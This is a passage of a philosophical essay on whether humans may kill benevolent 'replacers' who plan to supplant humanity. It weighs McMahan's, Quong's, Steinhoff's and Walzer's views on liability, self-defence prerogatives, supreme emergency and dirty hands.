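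The replacers' good intentions do little to protect them from liability. McMahan considers an ambulance driver who loses control of her vehicle on the way to an accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. Her purpose is admirable, but reaching the accident would not justify killing the pedestrian, so she is as liable to be harmed as someone driving to the shops. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to exempt her because of her purpose, since we would then have to decide whether to exempt a man taking his child to the doctor, a woman taking her dog to the vet and a philosopher on his way to a colloquium.

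The replacers' kindness and honesty may still limit how much harm they are liable to, because on McMahan's account liability varies with responsibility and blame. He suggests that if the pedestrian could save herself in a way that injured both her and the driver, she might have a duty to accept the injury, particularly a mild one, instead of killing him. Humans might likewise have to try persuasion, flight or sabotage before killing honest replacers, and accept some losses as a result, though they would not have to accept death. They would owe cruel invaders much less restraint.

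Not every replacer would be liable either, but some could be liable for helping to prepare the attack without fighting in it. McMahan gives the example of an official whose specious legal arguments make it possible for a government to introduce torture. If a woman who is about to be tortured could prevent it by inflicting a proportionate harm on him, he would have no grounds for complaint, even though he would never touch her. The same could be true of a replacer who stays at home and supplies the bad argument that leads others to attack.

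Steinhoff would draw the line according to what each person contributed. In his example, an assassin plans to kill an innocent person. One man marks the target for him, another sells him the rifle, and a cook serves him a meal. All three know his plan, but Steinhoff thinks only the first two are liable. On this view, the replacers who guide the weapons or knowingly supply them may be liable, but those who cook for the crew are not, and neither are any children on board. If a resister destroys the whole ship, she cannot justify killing the cooks and children by saying that the crew had lost their rights.

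## Deciding whether humans may fight replacers who have forfeited nothing

The cooks and children on the ship have done nothing to lose their rights. If McMahan is right about justified threateners, the crew has not lost theirs either. Suppose, then, that every replacer still has a right not to be killed. A human who kills one acts against that right, so she needs a justification that does not depend on the replacer having lost it.

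She lacks most of the usual justifications for killing, as do the villagers who are about to die under the bombers' debris. The bombers do not deserve to die, and they never consented to being shot at. The villagers also cannot claim that shooting is the lesser evil, since it would kill five people to save five and leave the 100 civilians to die as well. They may still have an agent-relative permission to shoot, because the lives at stake are their own. McMahan once defended such a permission but now rejects it. The philosopher Jonathan Quong has defended it at length.

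### Giving one's own life extra weight

In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong discusses a man thrown down a well by a villain. Like Thomson's critics, he denies that this man would violate your rights by falling on you, so the man keeps his own right to live. Quong still thinks you may infringe this innocent man's right by disintegrating him, because morality has to let people value their own lives more than is impartially justified.

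Quong says the same about the careful driver whose car goes out of control. McMahan counts this driver as liable, which Quong finds bizarre, because the driver took all the care others could ask of him. Quong thinks the pedestrian may still blow up the car to save herself, but since neither is in the wrong, a passer-by has no reason of justice to take her side rather than the driver's.

Without some limit, this permission would also let you grab a bystander and use her as a shield. Quong takes his limit from Warren Quinn, who distinguished *eliminative* harm, which removes an obstacle, from *opportunistic* harm, which uses someone as a means. Killing the falling man is eliminative because you would be safe if he vanished, whereas using the bystander as a shield is opportunistic because you need her body to stop the bullet. Quong thinks opportunistic harm is much worse, and that you may not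 justify it by giving your own life extra weight.

Humans would be safe if the replacers had never come, so shooting them is eliminative, and Quong's account seems to permit it. The replacers' own plan is also eliminative, since humanity is only an obstacle to them. But Quong's justification also requires a threat to one's own life, and at first nothing threatens theirs. Once humans open fire, a replacer who has kept his rights and is about to die could claim the same permission as the person shooting at him.

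McMahan gives an example in which both sides are right to fight. Guards at the Colosseum will kill two prisoners of war unless the prisoners fight each other to the death. Neither has a duty to die for the other, and it is better that one lives than that neither does, so each is justified in trying to win. McMahan used to think that the bombers and the villagers were in a similar position. If humans and replacers are too, a resister may shoot at a replacer, but she has no grounds for complaint if the replacer shoots back.

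The philosopher Victor Tadros objects that letting both sides fight favours the strong. He thinks that two shipwrecked people should toss a coin for a piece of flotsam that can carry only one of them. Steinhoff (2014), in *Why We Shouldn't Reject Conflicts*, answers that nobody is strong in every contest, since people who win fist fights may lose gunfights. He adds that Tadros himself lets the faster of two people outrun the slower when a bear chases them. The bear example is a good answer, but the point about strength does not carry over to the replacers, who would presumably win every kind of contest. Still, humans would be the ones to suffer from the mismatch, and a rule against fighting back would not make them safer.

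### Why McMahan gave the permission up

Suppose a murderer is chasing you and you can escape only across a narrow, wobbly public bridge where a woman is sitting. In one version, she will fall to her death if you run onto the bridge. In another, you have to shake her off before you can cross. Few people think you may do either. Yet shaking her off is eliminative, because you would escape just as well if she were not there. McMahan concludes that a permission strong enough to let the villagers kill the bombers would also let you kill the woman.

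Quong replies that the bridge has room for only one person and that the woman has a prior claim to the space. By taking it, you save yourself with something that belongs to her, which makes the killing opportunistic after all. McMahan accepts that using people's property can be a way of using them, as when a sick man seizes medicine that its owner needs to survive. But he doubts that sitting on a public bridge gives anyone such a claim, and he thinks it would be wrong to shake the woman off even if you owned the bridge. He seems right. Quong's reply would also make many evictions count as using people. Humans were on the earth first, so replacers who killed them merely to get the land would count as using them.

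McMahan also argues from numbers. Most people think the constraint against killing someone intentionally is much stronger than the constraint against killing someone as a side effect. Suppose the villagers could stop the raid only by setting off a device that would kill six bystanders but leave the bombers unhurt. If the villagers' permission is strong enough to let them kill five bombers intentionally, it should also be strong enough to let them kill six bystanders as a side effect. But hardly anyone thinks that five people may kill six bystanders to save themselves.

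Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, attacks Quong's distinction more directly, denying that we have any reason to think opportunistic killings are in general worse than eliminative ones. Ordinary murders support his view. If a man poisons his brother to inherit the whole estate, the killing is eliminative, because he would have been just as well off if the brother had never been born. Yet it is hardly better than an opportunistic killing, such as poisoning the brother for his kidneys.

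Ross also argues that with some threats there is no intuitive difference between eliminating and exploiting them. Suppose the villain has thrown two men down the well, one after the other. You can disintegrate both, or you can shoot the first so that his body knocks the second aside and saves you from him. Shooting the first uses him as a shield against the second, yet it hardly seems worse than disintegrating both. If anything it seems better, since one of them might live. Ross concludes that Quong has not explained why we may kill threats, not that we may never kill them.

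Quong admitted that saving one life, even your own, does not seem important enough to justify infringing someone else's right not to be killed. In *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016) he tries to answer this problem with Thomson's violinist example. Music lovers have connected your circulation to that of an unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Nearly everyone thinks you may unplug yourself. The violinist is not liable, and unplugging him does not produce the best outcome, so Quong infers that we may sometimes do serious harm to people who have forfeited nothing.

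Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist had no right to stay connected in the first place. People can lack a right without having forfeited it. Steinhoff notes in support that no Western court would let the violinist's dependants sue you for his death. The legal evidence is not really needed, because it is hard to see how anyone could acquire a right to another person's kidneys by being attached to them while that person slept. So you infringe no right of his by unplugging him, and the example supports only a human who refuses to lend the replacers her body, not a resister who wants to kill a replacer whose right to live is intact.

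### Steinhoff's narrower prerogative

The cases of the woman on the bridge and the six bystanders are a problem for Quong only if the extra weight you may give your own life counts in favour of *any* killing that would save you. He could say that it counts only in favour of killing people who endanger you. The woman and the bystanders endanger nobody, so it would not justify killing them.

Steinhoff's *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative* gives some reason to believe in permissions as specific as that. In one example, Norbert has waived his right to life in favour of anyone who needs to kill him to survive. Catherine needs $100,000 for life-saving treatment, and someone who dislikes Norbert will pay her that sum to kill him. Steinhoff doubts that she may. The case against her is stronger if Norbert is a scientist about to invent a drug that will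 save thousands of people from Ebola. But if Norbert attacked her, she would be permitted to kill him in self-defence, even though those thousands would go without the drug, and even if he attacked only because a villain had spiked his drink.

On Steinhoff's view, Norbert has no right that protects him from Catherine in any of these cases, so rights do not explain why she may kill him only when he attacks. Steinhoff concludes that people have a special prerogative to give great weight to defending themselves against attack. High enough stakes can override this prerogative.

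This is the restriction Quong needs, but Steinhoff does not offer it. He says in a note that his own prerogative cannot override an innocent person's right not to be killed. He thinks the villagers may shoot because the bombers are liable. So if the replacers have forfeited nothing, even Steinhoff, one of the firmest defenders of fighting back, does not permit the resister to kill them.

One could still combine Quong's willingness to infringe rights with Steinhoff's restriction to attackers. Defenders of this view would have to explain why being an attacker matters if the attacker has forfeited no rights by attacking. McMahan's later cases suggest part of an answer, though they support only responses much less severe than shooting.

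### From refusing to help to killing

*Refusing to help.* A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man trapped on a branch line has a switch that would turn it towards himself. Almost everyone thinks he may leave the switch alone, and McMahan assumes that the villagers likewise have no duty to bring about their own deaths to save the 100. So humans need not report for removal, or build the machines that will carry it out.

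*Hiding and fleeing.* A human who hides harms no replacer, although her survival may delay the better world. Steinhoff has a case that goes slightly further. A bear is chasing a stranger, and your father is about to save the stranger by setting off an explosion that will crush your arm in a landslide. Your father will stop if he sees you, so you only have to wave. Steinhoff thinks you may wave, although the stranger will then die. If you had to keep still, you would have to treat the stranger's survival as your own goal, even though your arm would be crushed.

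Steinhoff applies the same reasoning to people under attack from a justified bomber, arguing that they may fight because they need not share the bomber's goal. But someone who forbids you to shake the woman off the bridge is appealing to her right not to be killed, which you can respect without adopting her goals. The same could be true of the bombers if they have kept their rights. Steinhoff's reasoning shows that people need not co-operate in their own deaths, even by keeping still, but it doesn't settle whom they may kill to avoid dying.

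*Blocking the plan harmlessly.* Suppose a bystander is about to turn the trolley towards the man on the branch line, who has a switch that jams the bystander's. If the man need not turn the trolley towards himself, it seems he may also stop someone else from doing it. McMahan gives the villagers a similar device, a remote control that jams the plane's bomb bay doors. If they used it, they would live and the bombers would fly home unhurt, but the 100 civilians would die.

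The difference in numbers may not rule this out, even though the man on the branch line prevents the rescue of five people and the villagers prevent the rescue of 20 for each of themselves. McMahan argues that preventing people from being saved is morally closer to letting them die than to killing them. In his example, you may not defend yourself against a murderer by throwing a grenade that will also kill two bystanders. But you may shoot a murderer who is a surgeon, even if he was due to perform two life-saving operations tomorrow that nobody else could do. Two innocent people die as a result in each case, but only throwing the grenade seems disproportionate.

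He thinks that numbers matter. If enough lives depended on the raid, the villagers would have to let the bombers kill them, and if the number were larger still, they might even have to bring about their own deaths. He assumes that 100 is below the limit, but he does not say whether the limit is a total or a ratio. The difference matters for the replacers. If removing eight billion humans would save 160 billion other creatures, the ratio is the same as in the villagers' case, but the total is more than a billion times greater. A human saboteur would exceed any limit set as a total, but if only the ratio counts, she is in no worse a position than the villagers.

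If the replacers aim to bring new and happier beings into existence, nobody needs rescuing, so a human who can stop the plan without hurting anyone has a stronger case than the villagers have for jamming the doors. But her method must be harmless. Locking the doors of a weapons bay would qualify, while disabling the engines of a ship in flight would endanger everyone aboard.

*Killing replacers.* The villagers have reason not to shoot down the plane both because it would stop a rescue and because it would kill people who still have their right to live. The remote control case shows that stopping the rescue might be permissible on its own. To examine the killing separately, McMahan imagines cases in which the villagers can save themselves by killing the bombers without stopping the rescue. In all but one of these cases, the bombers have already destroyed the target and the debris is on its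 way to the village.

| What the villagers do | How the bombers die | McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the plane onto the target, which also saves the 100 | As a means | Not permissible |
| Steer the plane into the debris by remote control | As a shield | Not permissible |
| Set off an explosion that deflects the debris and destroys the plane | As a side effect of a new danger | Probably not permissible |
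| Push the debris away so that it hits the plane | As a side effect of redirecting a danger | Uncertain, leaning towards permissible |

McMahan is more lenient about redirecting the debris because of another trolley case. A bystander on one branch line could save five people by turning the trolley towards himself or towards a woman on a different branch. McMahan thinks that he may send it towards her, but that if she has a switch that will send it back, she may use it, although this will kill him. She would be returning a danger that he had chosen to put on her.

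This gives the combined view some of the explanation it was missing. Someone who directs a danger at you, even justifiably, may have less of a complaint than a bystander if you send the same danger back. Suppose the replacers release a gas, and the people in its path can save themselves only by turning on fans that will blow it towards the replacers' camp. If McMahan's leaning is right, they may turn on the fans. It does not follow that they may shell the camp, because a shell is a new danger. Many people will find it strange that the answer could depend on whether the gas was already in the air, and McMahan is unsure about the case.

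The bombers' profession might also matter. McMahan quotes an American counterinsurgency manual that obliges soldiers to "accept some risk to minimize harm to noncombatants". If soldiers ought to bear the risks of their own missions, villagers who push the debris back at the plane may be enforcing that duty. But the manual does not require soldiers to give up their lives, and not every duty may be enforced by others. A charity may not take money from your bank account because you ought to have donated it. The argument would not apply to civilian volunteers either. Whether it applies to the replacers depends on whether they have undertaken to protect the people in their way, and benevolent ones might well have done so.

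*Killing bystanders.* Nobody in this dispute thinks that a resister may kill large numbers of uninvolved people to save herself. Steinhoff explicitly denies that his argument permits it, whether she intends the deaths or merely foresees them. So even if she may shoot the crew of the ship, she needs a justification beyond her wish to survive to destroy it with the cooks and children on board.

### From one defender to eight billion

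An agent-relative permission belongs only to the person whose life is in danger. McMahan thinks that a neutral outsider may not jam the bomb doors, because he would save five people and 100 others would die as a result. Such an outsider might even be justified in preventing the villagers from using their device, provided he did not kill them. If the same holds for the replacers, visitors from a third planet may not help the humans with their sabotage and might be free to keep the humans away from the controls.

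Steinhoff would resist this last step. He thinks people have a claim-right to defend themselves that also holds against outsiders. A state would wrong its citizens by outlawing self-defence, and a police officer would wrong a woman by taking her gun while a murderer was shooting at her. But Steinhoff is discussing defence against aggressors, who he thinks have lost their right against defensive force. If the replacers have not lost that right, it is less clear that the visitors would wrong anyone by stopping humans from killing the replacers.

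Most people would let a father defend his daughter where a passer-by would have to stand aside. McMahan agrees that the father may be permitted to, but thinks his permission would come from his relation to her, whereas hers would come from the fact that her life is her own. It is therefore possible that he may kill a justified threatener on her behalf even though she may not do so herself. It is hard to say which relations are close enough. A wife or a brother might be, but merely belonging to the same species seems too weak a tie to justify killing.

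So humanity's permission to defend itself is at most eight billion small permissions, one for each person. A woman in Lima who shoots down a ship on its way to Jakarta is an outsider to that attack, unless the ship would come for her next. She might answer that she and the people in Jakarta have agreed to guard one another because nobody can survive alone. This would extend her permission somewhat, as long as her own life depends on the agreement. It would not extend the permission of a human whom the replacers have decided to spare. If they let the old live out their days, an eighty-year-old sniper would have to justify shooting by what he owes his grandchildren.

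The permission to favor oneself also does not grow with the number of people defended. Suppose, for illustration, that each of us may count her own life as worth ten strangers' lives. A woman defending only herself may then weigh 10 lives against those she takes. If she defends a village of five that includes her, she may weigh 14, or 2.8 for each person saved. If she defends all eight billion people, she may weigh 8,000,000,009, or almost exactly one each. The extra weight matters a great deal when she defends only herself, but in a war for the species it adds almost nothing to what an impartial judge would already count.

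The impartial case for saving people does grow with the number saved. Killing a thousand replacers to save eight billion humans would normally be the lesser evil by a huge margin. Humans cannot make that claim if the replacers have a lesser-evil justification of their own. But on the culpability account, the replacers also keep their rights if they have made a blameless moral mistake, and then their plan is wrong although nobody is liable. If that plan would only create new lives, humans could kill the crew as the lesser evil. Visitors from a third planet would have the same justification, and it could extend to the deaths of the cooks and children if nothing else would save humanity. Humans therefore have the broadest permission to fight when their attackers are in the wrong but not to blame, and this permission does not depend on preferring one's own side.

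A lone resister may kill only a few justified replacers, if any. In the draft paper *The Liability of Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan allows people to favour their own lives unless the killing does substantially more harm, impartially counted, than it prevents. He also thinks that one person may not kill a whole series of attackers who are barely responsible for endangering her. The replacers are fully responsible for what they do, but if they have forfeited nothing, it would be odd to give them less protection than people who have forfeited a little. A woman who blows up a ship with a crew of a thousand solely to save her own life has almost certainly gone too far, since the illustrative figures above would allow her to kill only ten.

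### If nobody living would die

The replacers may not intend to kill anyone. They could prevent further human births and look after the last generation until it dies out. A permission to save one's own life would then not justify fighting them, because no one's life would be at risk.

How much else humans have to defend depends on the method of replacement. If the replacers sterilise people by force, each victim suffers a serious harm, and Quong's permission covers serious harms short of death. She may at least block the procedure and struggle with those who carry it out, but it is doubtful that she may kill them. Most people think lethal force is proportionate against some non-lethal attacks, such as rape, but that judgment is about culpable attackers who have lost their rights, and the replacers have lost none.

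If the replacers only persuade people to stop having children, they do nothing that would justify using force against them. Those who object may argue against them and keep having children themselves. A resister also can't claim to be defending the people who will never be born unless she gives equal weight to the happier beings who will never exist if she wins.

She may say that this leaves out what she cares about most, the survival of humanity. Anyone who shares that concern has a good reason to block the plan harmlessly, and only an extremely strong opposing claim could forbid that. But the concern doesn't justify killing innocent strangers. If people were allowed to kill so that something they love would outlive them, the last speakers of a dying language would be allowed to shoot the well-meaning teachers whose schools were replacing it.

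Wars are the obvious counterexample, because nations often fight for things other than their citizens' lives, and many people approve. McMahan describes a small country that refuses to let in a larger neighbour, which can hold off an unjust invader only by fighting from the small country's territory. He supposes that the small country has the right to refuse, but that the neighbour is justified in entering by force as the lesser evil. Most people think that the small country may fight the neighbour.

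His historical example is the Winter War between Finland and the Soviet Union, which began in 1939. The Soviet government wanted a strip of Finnish land to defend Leningrad against the Nazis, and offered a larger area of its own in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviets invaded. McMahan asks us to suppose that the Finns were entitled to refuse and that the Soviets had a compelling lesser-evil justification. The later siege of Leningrad, in which more than a million civilians and another million Soviet soldiers died, shows that the danger was real. Yet almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns' war was just and admirable, and McMahan says that Finns still regard it almost as a holy war.

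The Finnish case is the resister's best evidence. The Finns were not facing extermination, and could have handed over the land and received more in return. They killed soldiers who, on McMahan's supposition, were justified. If they were right to kill for a border, it seems humans may kill to prevent the end of their species. McMahan's conclusion about the villagers suggests the opposite, and he does not go back to say whether the Finns were wrong.

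The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who admired the Finns did not share McMahan's supposition. They saw a dictatorship attacking a small democracy, and its soldiers as taking part in a crime. People who admire the Finns today can test their view by imagining that the exchange was honest, that nothing else would have protected Leningrad, and that everybody in Helsinki knew it. Some will still side with Finland. Others will think that it should have taken the land it was offered, and that its soldiers had no right to kill Russians to keep a frontier where it was. If they are right, common opinion about the war does not show that a nation may kill justified attackers.

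Even someone who sides with Finland on those terms would not approve of every means of winning. Suppose the Finns could have stopped the invasion only by poisoning Leningrad's water. Hardly anyone would say they were permitted to do that, although their cause and the odds against them would have been the same. A resister who is losing to the replacers will face similar temptations. She may find that they love their children and would leave at once if she took some of the children hostage and threatened to kill them. The hostages would be useful to her only because they are there, so taking them exploits people as clearly as using a human shield does. On Quong's account, she is not permitted to do it, however many humans it would save.

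A resister could respect all these limits, kill only the replacer who was about to kill her, and be permitted to do it. On Quong's account, she would still have infringed his right to live. Quong thinks that people who infringe a right owe compensation, in this case presumably to the replacer's family.

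## Testing for a wrong that remains: dirty hands and tragedy

A motorist who wrecks a fence while swerving to avoid a child owes the owner compensation. Some philosophers would say that killing is different, and that the resister ought to feel guilty even if she was right to shoot. Michael Walzer made the best-known case for this kind of guilt, though he was writing about politicians.

### The politician and the bombs

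Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who comes to power during a long colonial war by promising to end it. He goes straight to the colony to negotiate, but terrorists are attacking its capital. Soldiers have captured a rebel leader who probably knows the location of several bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to explode within twenty-four hours. The politician orders the soldiers to torture the man, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so during his campaign.

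Walzer thinks the politician was right to order the torture and is now guilty of a moral crime. Walzer compares him with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who kills in a just war and is sad about it. Augustine did not think such killing was wrong, so sadness was enough. But the politician still believes that torture is wrong, and Walzer agrees with him. Walzer says that overriding a moral rule does not cancel it.

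The way people defend themselves fits this. A justification typically denies any fault, whereas an excuse admits one and explains why the person could not help it. Walzer finds both in Hamlet's words to his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." Hamlet excuses himself with "must" and justifies himself with "to be kind," but he never denies being cruel.

Walzer also discusses firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is right, we should be glad when this spares the men undeserved guilt. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he never held that belief seriously, because someone who did would know that he was guilty whatever was in his rifle.

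Walzer wants the politician to be punished for what he did. He considers Machiavelli's prince, who wins glory and whose feelings we never learn, and Max Weber's tragic leader, who suffers in private and so decides his own punishment. He is most attracted to the Russian terrorists in a play by Albert Camus, who kill and then go willingly to their execution. Having to fit a penalty to the crime makes us look closely at the crime. Walzer concedes, however, that politicians with dirty hands rarely face an executioner.

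### Whose hands are dirty

Walzer's politician breaks a constraint for the greater good, saving the families in the apartment buildings. A resister who kills a justified replacer also breaks a constraint, but she sacrifices the greater good for her own people. If her act is right, it must be because she is permitted to favour herself and those close to her.

The replacers' commander is much more like the politician. If he has a lesser-evil justification, he orders the deaths of people who have forfeited no rights, because of the good it will do. If he is as kind and fair-minded as Williams's story makes him, Walzer would expect him to know he is guilty.

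Another difference is that Walzer's agent gets his hands dirty by doing what he *ought* to do, while the resister may only be permitted to fight. A woman who lives alone could let the replacer at her door kill her without wronging anybody. If she shoots him instead, she cannot say "I must" as Hamlet does. It is hard to see how a grave wrong could be permitted without being required. Her wish to live probably could not justify a killing bad enough to make guilt fitting. If it did justify the killing, the wrong was presumably lighter, and she owes his family amends but need not think herself guilty.

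A widow with two small sons asleep upstairs has a better claim to dirty hands. Nobody else will protect the boys, so she can say she had to shoot. Walzer allows that people can get their hands dirty in private life, although he thinks the problem arises most dramatically in politics. But his politicians chose careers in which they might have to do terrible things, and he says we learn nothing from their cases about what it would be like to *fall* into the dilemma. The widow did fall into it, so we should be slower to reproach her, but that makes no difference to the replacer she shot.

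### When a whole community is about to end

Walzer later discussed a case closer to the resister's. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain was justified in deliberately killing German civilians by bombing their cities while a Nazi victory seemed near and nothing else could prevent it. He called this situation a *supreme emergency*. C. A. J. Coady, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, says it lasted until roughly the end of 1941 and notes that Walzer condemned the later raids on Germany and Japan.

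In Walzer's 1973 article, a candidate could get dirty hands by promising school building contracts to a corrupt party boss in return for votes. In a later essay Walzer set a much higher bar, a supreme emergency in which a community's continued existence is threatened. He thought the end of a community's way of life would be the greatest loss we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". By that standard, humanity can be in a supreme emergency if any community can.

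Benbaji's *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* describes a great and evil state that is about to exterminate a small, decent community. The state threatens nobody else, and only weapons of mass destruction can stop it. On the usual understanding of Walzer's exemption, the community's leaders may use them, even if doing so kills more innocent people than it saves. Like the resister, they would be accepting a worse outcome for the sake of their own people.

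But the enemy in Benbaji's example is evil. Suppose instead that the threat is a river, which is about to drown everyone in a small valley. The people there can save themselves only by blowing up its bank, which will drown the people of a larger town. Few people would let them do it. So the survival of a community does not seem to be enough to justify killing a larger number of innocent people. Those who accept the exemption in Benbaji's case are probably moved by the thought that exterminators must not win, and that thought does not apply to benevolent replacers.

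She might reply that a river is not an attacker. But the replacers' cooks and children are not attackers either, and the exemption is meant to allow killing people like them. Whether she may kill the crew is a question about self-defence, and Walzer's doctrine does not help answer it.

*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether our enemies could also appeal to supreme emergency. Suppose an army is coming to free the slaves of a city whose way of life depends on slavery. If preserving a way of life were enough to justify killing innocents, the citizens would be allowed to bomb the soldiers' children, which is absurd. The replacers object to human prejudices, so they could say that humans are in the slave-owners' position. A resister has a good answer if the replacers mean to kill everyone, because the slaves and the children would die too. But that answer depends on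 the rights of the people who would die, not on the value of the community.

Walzer does not think such rights are enough to justify killing bystanders. He says individuals may not strike at innocent people even to save their own lives: "They can only attack their attackers." Communities seem to have more freedom, but he admits he is not sure how to explain this without attributing to communal life a kind of transcendence he does not believe it has. Coady objects that a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp could also say that necessity knows no rules. He thinks Walzer confuses the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, and that conquered peoples have often adapted and even flourished.

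Humans could not adapt to having no successors, so Coady's last point does not apply to them. Others have tried to defend Walzer. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, argues that the exemption is narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, reads him as valuing communities only for what they do for individuals, whose identities they shape. On this reading, the last generation of humans would suffer a disaster even if the replacers killed nobody, because its members would grow old in a world that was closing down around them. But it is hard to believe that even this serious loss would entitle them to kill the children of the people looking after them.

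A resister comes closest to Walzer's politician if the replacers are blamelessly mistaken, because destroying their ship, with cooks and children aboard, could then be the lesser evil. The children's deaths would be a side effect, but Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that Walzer is wrong to restrict dirty hands to intentional killing. A woman who destroys the ship to prevent eight billion deaths, knowing that children are aboard, has dirty hands if anyone does.

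### Obligations that outlast a decision

Walzer relies on the idea that a rule can still hold after we have rightly overridden it. Williams defended a similar idea in "Ethical Consistency", an early essay about whether obligations can really conflict. There is a short argument that they cannot, which we can apply to the widow:

1. She ought to protect her sons.
2. She ought not to kill a replacer who has forfeited nothing.
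3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
5. But the only way to protect her sons is to kill the replacer.

These claims cannot all be true. People who think that obligations never conflict reject the first or the second, and say that one of the obligations did not apply after all. Williams rejected the third. He thought each obligation can be real even though no one could be obliged to fulfil both, so deciding which to fulfil does not make the other disappear. He compared conflicting obligations with conflicting desires. When I satisfy one of two conflicting desires, I may still want what I have missed, whereas when I give up one of two conflicting beliefs, nothing is left of it.

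Williams's evidence is *agent-regret*, the regret a person feels because she was the one who made something happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him gives the example of a ship's officer in a dangerously overcrowded lifeboat. He keeps others from climbing in by hitting their heads and hands with an oar. This saves as many lives as possible, but the memory torments him. It would be wrong to tell him not to give it a second thought. The entry concludes that his anguish is justified, and not because it will make him behave better.

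But agent-regret does not show that someone did wrong. Williams's example is a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be obtuse to tell him he needn't feel bad, but he has not broken any obligation. The officer may not have wronged anyone either, if the swimmers had no right to board a boat they would have sunk. A resister could feel agent-regret about killing a cruel invader who had lost every right against her. So her feelings, like those of the father at the lake, don't settle whether she did wrong. We have to ask whether she owed something to the person she killed.

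### Nielsen and Coady against the remainder

Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, asks whether people who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. According to Coady, he answers that they are not if they chose the lesser evil, which is what an agent should always do. They feel guilty because they acted against what would be a deep constraint in other circumstances.

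Walzer's firing squad story does not refute this. It shows that guilt is harder to dispel when someone seriously believes he did wrong. But that belief might be false, and in the version that matters Walzer asks us to assume that we share it. Nielsen could say that a man who shot a prisoner for overriding reasons was mistaken to condemn himself. The review *Conflictual Moralities, Ethical Torture* separates guilt from wrongdoing in another way. It holds that a politician in a dirty hands situation may be a moral person even if she does not believe herself guilty. If so, Walzer is also wrong to say that we can know a moral politician by his guilt.

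Nielsen's argument clears the politician of wrongdoing but not the resister, because by assumption the resister did not choose the lesser evil. If morality required everyone to choose it, her act would be unjustified, and so not a case of dirty hands. To be justified, she needs a permission to favour her own side, and someone who relies on that permission can hardly tell the dead replacer's family that his death was for the best.

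Coady raises different doubts, pointing out that we can regret acts that were not wrong at all, such as punishing a child by withdrawing a privilege. He also considers ways to make sense of the claim that an act is both right and wrong. One is that morality forbids the act but necessity, which is separate from morality, overrules it. Coady finds this coherent but thinks it may be false. He cites Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in the Belsen concentration camp, who recorded her argument with a professor there. The professor claimed that the need to survive had superseded morality in the camp, and she replied that this amounted to betraying one's principles to save one's skin. A resister who defended taking the replacers' children hostage by appealing to the need to survive would have to answer her objection.

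*Threshold deontology* avoids the contradiction more simply, by holding that a constraint gives way once the stakes are high enough. But breaking the constraint is then not wrong, so no moral remainder is left. Coady suspects that believers in dirty hands have rejected absolute prohibitions but are still attached to their flavour. He also reports a difficulty with Walzer's demand that the politician be punished. If the politician did right, it is wrong to punish him, so we dirty our own hands by doing it and deserve punishment too, and so on without end.

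Part of this can be answered. The threshold view treats a constraint as one consideration to weigh against others, but we also owe it to the potential victim not to torture him. Suppose the politician's prisoner survives but needs years of treatment. Even if the torture was justified, he has a claim on the state that other patients do not. In a footnote, Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have "a duty to make reparations". Such a duty is a moral remainder that does not depend on anyone's feelings, and it is absent from Coady's example of the punished child.

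It does not establish guilt, though, and Walzer notes that Nozick does not use the word. A reasonable way to tell when compensation is not enough is to ask whether the victim, knowing all the facts, would have good reason to accept what was done to him. If he would, the person who harmed him may owe him an explanation and a payment. If he would not, and the harm was grave, it is not clear that she can settle the matter by paying. Nielsen would still say that she cannot be guilty of doing what was right. But his reason is that she made the correct choice, which does not address the victim's complaint.

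### To whom the resister owes anything

A resister could owe something to the replacers she killed, to other beings who are worse off because she won, or to the beings who would have existed if she had lost.

*The replacers she killed.* If they were liable to be killed, she owes them nothing. If they were not, their families can ask her for an explanation. McMahan's case of two prisoners in the Colosseum, who are both right to fight, suggests how much she owes. We would think well of the survivor if he found the dead man's family, told them how he had died and shared the prize with them, but we would not think the survivor had committed a crime. A replacer who came to kill the widow's sons has even less reason to complain, because he could have stayed away and he knew she had no duty to let them die. He would have reason to accept her explanation, though he might also think that his family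 should not go hungry.

The cook's daughter on the ship did not threaten anyone. She has no reason to accept being killed because a stranger wanted to live, or loved her own children, or hoped that her species would survive. Guilt is most fitting for this killing if the resister was justified in destroying the ship, but if she wasn't, she has simply done a terrible wrong.

*Beings who exist and lose because she won.* One example is a pig on a factory farm that the replacers would have closed. The resister did not put it there, but she prevented its rescue. By McMahan's argument, that is morally closer to letting it suffer than to making it suffer, so its complaint against her is weaker than that of someone she killed. Its complaint is also easier to address, because the pig is still alive and she could work to have the farm closed. If humans go on running such farms behind the defences she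 built, her justification to the animals inside grows weaker over time.

She should not have to do this alone, since every surviving human would benefit from her victory, as McMahan's diabetic did from the insulin. Coady discusses Stephen de Wijze's view that all citizens of a democracy, including dissenters, should help compensate the victims of their leaders' dirty hands, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady doubts that dissenters share the guilt, but he separates responsibility for a bad act from responsibility for repairing it. By the same reasoning, a man who spent the war in a cave could owe something to the dead replacers' families without having done anything wrong.

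Other beings would lose only a benefit. The existing replacers might have had a more pleasant life with the earth to themselves, but humans did not owe them the earth. A homeowner who refuses to sell to a developer can disappoint him without owing him compensation.

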